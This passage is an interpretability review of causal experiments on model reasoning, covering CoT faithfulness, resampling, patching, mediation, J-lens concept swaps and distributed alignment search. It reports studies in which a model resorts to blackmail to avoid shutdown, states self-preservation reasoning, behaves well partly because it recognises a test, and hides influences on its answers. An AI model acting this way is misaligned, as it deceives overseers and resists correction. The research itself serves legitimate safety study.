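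According to *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of the work, cutting or corrupting the reasoning affected answers most on logical reasoning tests and least on tests of general knowledge. Replacing the reasoning with dots did not bring the same benefits, so the improvement did not come from extra computing time alone. The improvement also did not seem to depend on the exact phrasing of the reasoning. On most tasks, the reasoning of larger and more capable models was less faithful by these measures.

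That last finding shows that the written steps were unnecessary, but not that the model did not use them when they were there. A capable model may be able to calculate 5! without writing anything down, so its answer would stay the same however the steps were edited. The models are now old, but the tests are still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four in a comparison between languages.

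Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the approach to reasoning models, which think at length before presenting their steps and answer. They replaced either the thinking or the presented steps with randomised reasoning, or added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect number. The table shows DeepSeek-R1's percentage accuracy on two kinds of arithmetic.

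| Change | Three-digit multiplication | Nine-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Preliminary thinking randomised | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Presented steps randomised | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Wrong suggestion added | 98.2 | 97.8 |

To compare models with different starting accuracies, Fu and colleagues divide each fall in accuracy by the starting accuracy, which is the largest fall possible. In multiplication, intervening on the presented steps lowers accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, a relative treatment effect of (99.0 − 65.2)/99.0, or 34.1%.

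The test randomised the preliminary thinking but left the presented steps in place, along with anything the thinking had contributed to them. It measures only the influence of the thinking that bypasses those steps, so the tiny effect does not mean that the thinking was useless.

Fu and colleagues call a result ideal if the reasoning significantly affects accuracy and the wrong suggestion does not. They tested five ordinary models and five reasoning models on six tasks each. The ordinary models gave the ideal result in 9 of 30 cases, and the reasoning models in 19 of 30. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, did best, with ideal results on five tasks each. The other three reasoning models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output, gave ideal results on three tasks each.

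These counts depend heavily on statistical significance. The wrong suggestion lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 0.8 points in multiplication, which was not significant and so counts as no effect, and by 1.8 points in addition, which was significant and disqualifies the result. Significance also depends on the number of questions. A relative effect of 7.1% was not significant for GPT-4 on a logic test with 204 questions, while one of 8.3% was significant for DeepSeek-R1 on a logic test with 600.

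The benefit of reinforcement learning also looks smaller on the continuous measure. Reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen model's number of ideal results from one to four out of six. But the average relative effect of the model's reasoning on its answer fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%, and the effect of the wrong suggestion fell from 7.5% to 5.5%.

### Letting the model write the replacement

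DeepSeek-R1 would be very unlikely to write randomised reasoning itself. A model given such text in place of a reasoning step may correct or ignore it, which makes the original step look unimportant. The text may also derail the model and make the step look more important than it was. The experiment correctly measures the effect of the inserted text, but this may differ from the effect of the step in an ordinary run.

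Resampling avoids the problem by having the model write the alternative. The researcher keeps only the reasoning before a chosen sentence, has the model continue from there many times, and compares the answers with those from runs that keep the sentence. Because the earlier text is the same in every run, chance alone decides which sentence comes next, as in a randomised trial, so no hidden confounder can link that sentence to the answer.

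Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a model with 14 billion weights. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated 100 continuations for each sentence they studied. They define the importance of sentence S as

D_KL[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

Here p(A) is the distribution of final answers when S stays, and p(A′ | T ≉ S) is the distribution when the model instead writes a sentence T with a different meaning from S. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if they are the same.

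Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Under an older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effects. Both results make sense because a calculation can be essential to the answer, but the model will usually do it anyway once it has chosen a plan.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence. That sentence sharply raised the chance of reaching the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, so the pattern may not hold for easy ones.

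*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares resampling with artificial edits. In its main scenario, a model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes responds with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point changed the blackmail rate much more than handwritten sentences or sentences from other runs, which had little effect. Some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail.

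Resampled sentences had a smaller advantage over handwritten ones in the text immediately after the insertion, where they changed the model's immediate plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 64.7% for handwritten sentences. Resampling makes the inserted text more natural, but it is still a compound treatment, because a resampled sentence may contain more than the intended meaning. For example, a model that expresses doubt on its own may give a reason that fits the situation, which a stock handwritten sentence lacks.

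A model may repeat the point of a deleted sentence later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts. In runs where they never returned, the distribution of responses hardly changed, with a divergence of 0.001–0.003.

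This is evidence that such statements contribute little to the blackmail. It doesn't show that the threat of shutdown is irrelevant, since the emails describing it remained in the prompt. The comparison is also no longer fully randomised, because it selects runs by what the model wrote after the change. Runs in which the model never mentions survival again may differ in other ways.

Resampling can also show how a hint works when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and picked 40 solutions that adopted this answer without mentioning the professor. They then added longer and longer portions of each solution to a prompt without the hint. The more of the solution they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. But the researchers had selected solutions that ended in that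 answer, and unhinted reasoning towards the same answer would probably have a similar effect. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint, which is more direct evidence that the hint affected the reasoning.

The same group estimated that the sentences in Qwen3-8B's reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the effect of applicants' apparent race and gender on its hiring decisions. This is weaker evidence than resampling would give, because the estimate comes from a regression on the presence or absence of sentences. The researchers note that "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always precedes a rejection but has hardly any effect of its own.

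### Stated reasons and measured effects

A model may also state which factors influenced its answer. We can check such statements by changing each factor and measuring what happens.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose Candidate A 26% of the time when A was a man and B a woman. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender.

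Matton and colleagues give each factor two scores. The first is its causal effect, the divergence between the answer distributions before and after the change, averaged over the possible changes. For gender in the nursing example, this is

0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42 nats

The second is the share of explanations that present the factor as an influence, which here is 0. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across all the factors in a question. A high correlation means that the explanations mention the more influential factors more often, but they may still mention them too rarely. For example, a model that cited the only influential factor in 10% of its explanations, and no other factor, would get a perfect score.

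Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested individual answers from eleven frontier models. Each prompt contained a question and a user's suggested answer, and the model had to state whether it had relied on the suggestion. They then removed the suggestion and ran the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it and gave the suggested answer at most once without it. They counted it as not influential if the model had rejected it, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it.

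Nine of the eleven models acknowledged only 1–31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also claimed to have relied on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55% of influential suggestions and claimed to have relied on 23% of the others. It was therefore right about 55% of the first group and 77% of the second, and the average, 66%, was the highest of the eleven models. Guessing would give 50%.

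Labels based on four reruns are noisy. A model that gives the suggested answer 30% of the time without the suggestion still has a 65% chance of giving it at most once in four runs. As the colour example showed, fresh runs also cannot establish what one particular sampled answer would have been. These errors lower the measured scores, but they can hardly explain why most models acknowledged so few influential suggestions.

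Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on their own answers, correcting only the final statement about whether they had relied on the suggestion. This raised one model's score from 49% to 86%. A rule that reports reliance whenever the answer matches the suggestion scores 76–89%, so the score alone is less impressive than it looks. But when the answer does match, the rule is no better than chance, while the trained models could still distinguish suggestions that had mattered from those that had not. A model trained instead to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning did so with 74% accuracy, but its final statements stayed at chance.

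A model's written reasoning can affect its answer even when it omits something else that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases in which the reasoning does not mention a hint, replaces the reasoning with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the reasoning affected the answer despite being incomplete.

None of these experiments can identify the computation behind an effect. Two models that gave the same probabilities after every possible text would get identical results in all of them, even if their internal computations differed. In the nursing example, GPT-3.5 might represent each candidate's gender and use it in the comparison, or it might respond to an association between the words "woman" and "nurse". Testing other wordings could make one explanation more plausible, but finding which internal states produce the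 effect requires changing those states.

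## Experiments on internal states

Researchers can change a model's internal states only if they have its weights, so most of this work uses open models, and the rest comes from developers studying their own models.

### Removing, patching and steering

An intervention may target the whole internal state at one layer and position, or only part of what goes into it, such as the output of one attention head. The attention term in each layer is the sum of the outputs of several heads, each of which selects certain earlier positions and copies information from them. We call the chosen vector h.

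Removal, or ablation, tests whether the model needs h. Researchers replace h with zero, with its mean over many texts, or with its value on another text drawn at random. The choice affects the result. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 5 on average and 6 on the prompt under study. Zeroing removes all 6, including the 5 that isn't specific to this prompt and that later layers may rely on. Using the mean removes only the difference of 1, but the mean of many vectors may not resemble any of them. A value from another text is one the model actually produced, but it also brings in information about that text, so researchers average the results over many draws.

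Patching replaces an internal state h with its value from a run on a second prompt, usually one that differs from the first in one respect. It tests whether h carries that difference to the output.

Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α:

h ← h + αv

Researchers can add a vector v, scaled by α, to an internal state h to test whether a change in that direction is enough to produce a behaviour. This doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses v, because a large α can move the state far outside its usual range. To remove the direction v and keep the rest of the state, researchers subtract h's component along v, which is (h·v)v if v has length 1.

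### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect between the routes it takes. A mediator is a variable through which a cause passes on some of its effect. Take the prompts x₀, "The engineer said that", and x₁, "The nurse said that". Let the outcome Y be the log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" as the next token, and let the mediator M be the output of one attention head. Y(x, m) is then the outcome when the model reads prompt x and the researcher sets the head's output to m. The standard definitions are

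total effect = Y(x₁, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

direct effect = Y(x₁, M(x₀)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

indirect effect = Y(x₀, M(x₁)) − Y(x₀, M(x₀))

The direct effect covers every route except the one through this head. A doctor could never observe Y(x₁, M(x₀)) in a patient, because it would mean giving a drug while some bodily response stayed exactly as it would have been without the drug. In a network it takes one patch. Suppose the four possible runs give these results:

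| Prompt | Head's output taken from | Y, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| engineer | engineer | −1.0 |
| engineer | nurse | 0.8 |
| nurse | engineer | 1.4 |
| nurse | nurse | 2.0 |

The total effect is 3.0, the direct effect 2.4 and the indirect effect 1.8. The direct and indirect effects add up to 4.2, more than the total, because the head and the rest of the network have partly overlapping effects. Patching the head's "nurse" output into the engineer prompt moves the margin by 1.8. Patching its "engineer" output into the nurse prompt reduces it by only 0.6, since the other routes still carry most of the information.

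Restoring a behaviour and breaking it therefore provide different evidence. If patching a component restores the behaviour while everything else comes from the other prompt, the component is sufficient in that setting; if patching it breaks the behaviour while everything else is intact, it is necessary. A component that fails one of these tests may still matter. If it has a backup, it can be sufficient without being necessary. When two heads must both supply something, each is necessary but not sufficient, because replacing either one breaks the behaviour but patching in only one restores nothing.

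*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect slightly differently, as the change in output when the prompt stays the same and the mediator takes an alternative value. In the example, the size of that effect is 0.6 on the nurse prompt and 1.8 on the engineer prompt, so researchers who report "the indirect effect" of a head need to say which prompt they held fixed.

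### From pronouns to circuits

The example is modelled on *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which made the approach popular. They used sentences about professions to score individual neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 by how much of the effect on pronouns passed through them, and found that most of the effect passed through a small part of the network.

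Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied the idea to facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the program saves every internal state.
2. The model reads the same text with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable.
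3. The model repeats the noisy run, but the program restores one saved state at a chosen layer and position.

In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one middle-layer state at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of MLPs, the small networks that process one position at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject, and developed ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one such MLP.

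Other researchers looked for whole mechanisms, called circuits, which are sets of connected components that account for a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to keep a later group, the name movers, from attending to "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with mean values, the margin between the two names was still 87% of its usual size. This is evidence that the circuit is sufficient for the task, at least on sentences built from the same templates.

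### Information the model does not use

Probes, which only read internal states, are an older and easier method. The sentiment experiments showed that a successful probe doesn't establish that the model uses what the probe finds. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing, and even some causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

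Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, compared reading internal states with intervening on them in latent reasoning models. Before answering, these models feed an internal state back in as the next input for several steps, instead of writing out their reasoning. Earlier researchers had decoded the intermediate results of sums from these "latent thoughts" and interpreted them as a scratchpad. Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small, including a control in which fixed, learned tokens replaced the recurrent states. Overall, the control's thoughts matched the correct intermediate results more often than those of CODI, the model for which others had proposed the scratchpad, so the recurrence was not what produced the readable numbers.

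They then removed the thoughts altogether. The table shows percentage accuracy with and without them.

| Model | Graph puzzles, with → without | Arithmetic, with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| Coconut, disrupted training order | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Control with fixed tokens | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |

On the graph puzzles, most of the models did just as well without any thoughts. Removing the thoughts made the model in the second row better at arithmetic.

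Patching gave a different picture. Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a problem, then on a partner problem with a different answer, and patched states from the original run into the partner run. They measured how far the output distribution was from the original one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and defined

indirect effect = 1 − KL(patched run) / KL(unpatched partner run)

A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the original output. In arithmetic, patching all the thoughts together restored more of the output than patching any other part, even in the model that did better without the thoughts. Both results can hold because the thoughts strongly influenced that model's answers, often for the worse, and the measure counts a return to the original output as success even if the original answer was wrong.

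### Finding a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that the causal tracing effect at a layer of GPT-J barely helps predict whether editing a fact there will succeed, even though tracing is meant to show where the model stores the fact. The study compared tracing effects with editing success across the layers of this model, which has 6 billion weights. With the editing method ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for the particular fact raised this to 94.8%. In variants of the editing task that resembled tracing more closely, tracing added at most about 3 percentage points.

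Tracing may still correctly show where information flows. Restoring a state shows that it carries enough information about the Space Needle to bring back "Seattle". An edit has to make the model output a new answer, which it can do by adding that answer to the running sum at any layer from which later layers can read it. The best layer for the edit need not be the one the old answer came from.

Conversely, a successful edit gives very little evidence about where the model had stored the original behaviour. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location, and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. Engineers who only want to change the behaviour can still choose the layer by trial and error.

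### When later layers compensate

Wang and colleagues met another difficulty when they removed all the name movers, the heads in their circuit that copy "Mary" to the output. The margin between the names fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying.

McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of self-repair in a model with 7 billion weights. Because a transformer adds up the contributions of its layers, they could calculate how much each attention layer contributed to the right answer's score directly, rather than through later layers. Interpretability researchers often call this contribution the layer's direct effect, but it differs from the direct effect in the nurse example. McGrath and colleagues then removed the layer and measured how far the score fell. If a layer contributes 2.0 to the score and removing it lowers the score by 0.6, the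 later layers have made up 1.4, or 70%. They found roughly this level of compensation in the middle layers, where it was strongest. Later attention layers contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's score, lowered it less. The model can't have learned to compensate from training with parts missing, because it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training.

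Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after removing single attention heads in several families of models. It was incomplete and varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes the network overcorrected. They traced part of it to a step in which the model rescales the final state to a standard size before computing its scores. Removing one contribution therefore enlarges the others automatically. "Repair" is a misleading word for this part, since no component changes what it does. The rescaling could account for up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

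A small effect from ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. To check, researchers can prevent this by holding the later components at their original values during the ablation.

### Swapping a concept in the middle of a calculation

Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. Its experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, combine reading and intervening in one method. The researchers wanted a vector for each word that the model might say. For a thousand prompts, they calculated how a tiny change in the state at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final-layer state at that position and every later one, t′. Averaging these derivatives gives a matrix for each layer:

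J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns the model's final states into scores gives one "J-lens" vector for each token in the vocabulary. A state that points strongly along the "spider" vector makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to say "spider" now or later.

To swap one concept for another, the researchers put the two vectors into a matrix V and compute the state's coordinates along them, c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. They then set

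h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two coordinates. If the state has 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it ends up with 1 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". The part of the state perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" ranked high in the J-lens reading of the model's middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step for a random alternative from the same category produced the answer that fit the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

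The "ant" vector might work only because it contains some "6", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it works out the number.

Other experiments tested whether these vectors matter more than other directions that carry the same concept. For each unstated concept, the researchers averaged the states from prompts that implied it in different ways, without using the J-lens. They split each average into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Then they repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

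| What the researchers swapped | Trials that gave the new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The mediation experiment in the last row shows that most of the remainder's effect on the answer came through changes to the J-lens coordinates in later layers. It is weaker evidence that the remainder has no separate route to the answer, because holding the coordinates at their original values keeps the original concept at full strength, and the remainder had to override it. The nurse example shows how much an effect can depend on what the other routes carry at the time.

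The researchers compare the space of J-lens vectors to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain broadcasts a few items to many processes at once. If the comparison holds, one swap should work for different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent in the model's answers. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the original state represented only weakly along their J-lens vectors. The model may process small numbers outside this space, or the vectors for number words may poorly capture how it represents them.

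Some of the most informative swaps had no effect. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage with a question about it, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state at the question's tokens. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it asked the model to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in both tasks, so the readings alone would have suggested that the model was using it in both. The experiment used only eight passages, but the contrast between the tasks was nearly complete.

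Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a wide band of layers had a similarly selective effect. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly suffered. The researchers kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so the loss was not simply an inability to produce the answer. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning.

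The researchers also told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal states, and then planted one. The model reported the planted concept in 54% of trials. After the researchers removed the attention heads that best transmit J-lens vectors between positions, about 1% of the heads in the middle layers, it did so in 9%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers caused no such drop, so losing that many heads does not by itself explain the result.

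In the blackmail scenario described earlier, where an executive plans to shut the model down, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readings while the model was still processing the prompt. When the researchers removed 28 directions for words like these, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore part of the reason for the good behaviour, although the model still declined in 93% of runs. The removed directions included those for "sham" and "fals", so removing them could also have weakened the model's concern about dishonesty in general. The 180 runs came from only six prompts.

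Anthropic has a practical reason to want such readings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. His team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to using interpretability in current safety work. The J-lens is limited for that purpose because it covers only concepts with a single-token name. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) adapts the method to models that process images. It instead builds a set of word directions for each visual concept and tests them by intervention.

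### Back to single neurons

Directions such as the J-lens vectors became popular partly because individual neurons seemed hopelessly hard to interpret. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP. It computes a single number, its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the internal state. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so researchers trained other networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to find directions with a clearer meaning.

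Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that this judgement relied too much on what a neuron responds to and too little on what it adds. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The connection between these prompts is clear only from the neuron's output, which adds "John" in both cases.

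The researchers tested such interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A moved output would have a different effect if its vector's meaning changed from layer to layer, but the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This would help explain why tracing a fact to one layer is a poor guide to editing it, since no single layer holds the whole fact.

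In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a steering vector that switches on in certain contexts, because it adds a fixed vector whenever its activation is high enough. The neurons they chose for steering worked about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This isn't evidence against their causal role, because a classifier can use any information in the model's internal state, whether or not the model acts on it.

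Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a much larger ablation on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also tested written descriptions of neurons by intervention. After ablating a neuron, they had a language model predict its strong activations from the description alone and used the predictions in place of the missing values. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The test is demanding because a vague description might match the right passages and still give the wrong values.

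The 92.2% figure is less impressive than it sounds. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but many more of them (about 286,000 compared with 14,000). The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has an expert that processes every token, and they removed none of its neurons. Counting those neurons raises the share kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

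These totals are for predicting all kinds of ordinary text, and a single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. According to inneratom-ai, the research group Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to the model's behaviour.

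## Tests of a whole algorithm against the network

Researchers can know which parts of a network affect an answer without knowing what those parts compute. A network that adds three numbers a, b and c might add a and b first, b and c first, or all three in one step. These procedures always give the same sum, but researchers can distinguish them by patching an internal state, provided they first work out what answer each procedure would give after the patch.

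### Predicting the result of a patch

We can write the first procedure as a small structural causal model with one intermediate variable, S:

S = a + b

output = S + c

To test it, researchers need an alignment, which states which internal states of the network play the role of each variable in the algorithm. Suppose they align S with a state h. The Stanford AI Lab uses an adding network like this one to explain the next step, an interchange intervention:

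1. Run the algorithm and the network on a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. In the algorithm, S is 9. Save the network's h.
2. Run the algorithm on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, but set S to 9. It answers 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the base input, but replace h with the saved state.

Step 3 is ordinary activation patching. Step 2 adds a precise prediction. If the network also answers 12, that is evidence for the alignment.

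It is weak evidence, though, because the answer would also be 12 if h held b + c. The patch would bring in 11, and the network would add 1. The two hypotheses agree only because a and c are both 3 higher in the source than in the base. They predict different answers for the base input in the Stanford example, 1 + 3 + 5. The table shows the network's answer after a patch from 4 + 5 + 6.

| What h actually holds | Base 1 + 2 + 3 | Base 1 + 3 + 5 |
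|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a only | 9 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 9 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score poorly if it reaches its answers in a different way from the algorithm. The score needs a baseline because, on a yes-or-no task, a patch with no effect can agree with the algorithm about half the time.

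Developers can also train a network to pass the test by adjusting its weights until its patched answers match the algorithm's. The aim is then to build a network with a chosen structure rather than to discover the structure of an existing one.

Causal abstraction is the general relation behind the test. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. A map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if

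τ(result of L under i) = result of H under ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm also has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. Geiger and colleagues show that many other methods are special cases of this framework. Mediation analysis, for instance, tests an algorithm with three variables in a chain: the input, the mediator and the output.

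### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries something else. Suppose two neurons hold

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

and the later layers compute −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals S + c. The base input 1 + 2 + 3 gives the state (−0.6, 4.2), and the source 4 + 5 + 6 gives (0.6, 10.8). Patching only the first neuron produces 5.76, patching only the second produces 15.24, and patching both produces 15. No choice of neurons gives 12, although the network does use S.

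Rotating the state solves the problem, because 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals S and −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals c. In these coordinates, the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing only the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (9, 3). This rotates back to the neuron values (3, 9), and the network outputs 12.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a layer, a position and a number k of coordinates for the variable. Start with a random rotation R.
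2. Draw a base and a source input, and use the algorithm to compute the answer y that the swap should produce.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two states, giving Rh_base and Rh_source.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of Rh_base with those of Rh_source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
5. Adjust R to make y more probable, leaving the network's own weights alone.
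6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

The program learns only from the answers that the algorithm predicts, without any information about where the network keeps S. A high score could therefore mean that R picks out a variable the network uses, or that R pushes the network towards those answers in some other way.

An early application was the hierarchical equality task, in which a subject sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use versions of it to study abstract thought in children and chimpanzees. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the developers of DAS could not match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons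 in a trained network, but could match it after rotating the network's activations.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion weights. The model had to decide whether a price lay between two limits. Their version of DAS also learned how many coordinates to swap, so the researcher didn't have to choose k. They found that the model matched well with an algorithm that checks each limit separately and then combines the two results. This was early evidence that DAS could work on a full-sized language model, though on a very simple problem.

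As methods multiplied, researchers needed a common test. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods on four tasks and five models. The benchmark has two tracks:

- **Circuits.** Methods rank a model's components and connections by importance. The score reflects how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour, so a method does well if it can preserve the behaviour with few parts. Methods that estimate importance from gradients, or that learn which parts to switch off, did best.
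- **Causal variables.** Methods propose a location in the model and a way to divide the state there into features. The benchmark intervenes on the proposed features and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS did best.

In the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The comparison with DAS is somewhat uneven, because DAS trains on the algorithm's predicted answers and sparse autoencoders do not. Still, the result gives little support for using those features to locate a known variable.

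A later competition used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries that replaced the rotation with a non-linear map, such as a small neural network, were substantially better at locating causal variables. Perhaps models store some variables in a form that no rotation can isolate. But a more flexible map also has more ways to produce the desired answers by itself.

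### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this second possibility has no limit in principle. They replace the rotation with an alignment map φ, which can be any reversible recoding of a layer's states. As in DAS, researchers recode the states, swap some coordinates and decode the result with φ⁻¹. The theorem states that if φ is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is a perfect match for any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

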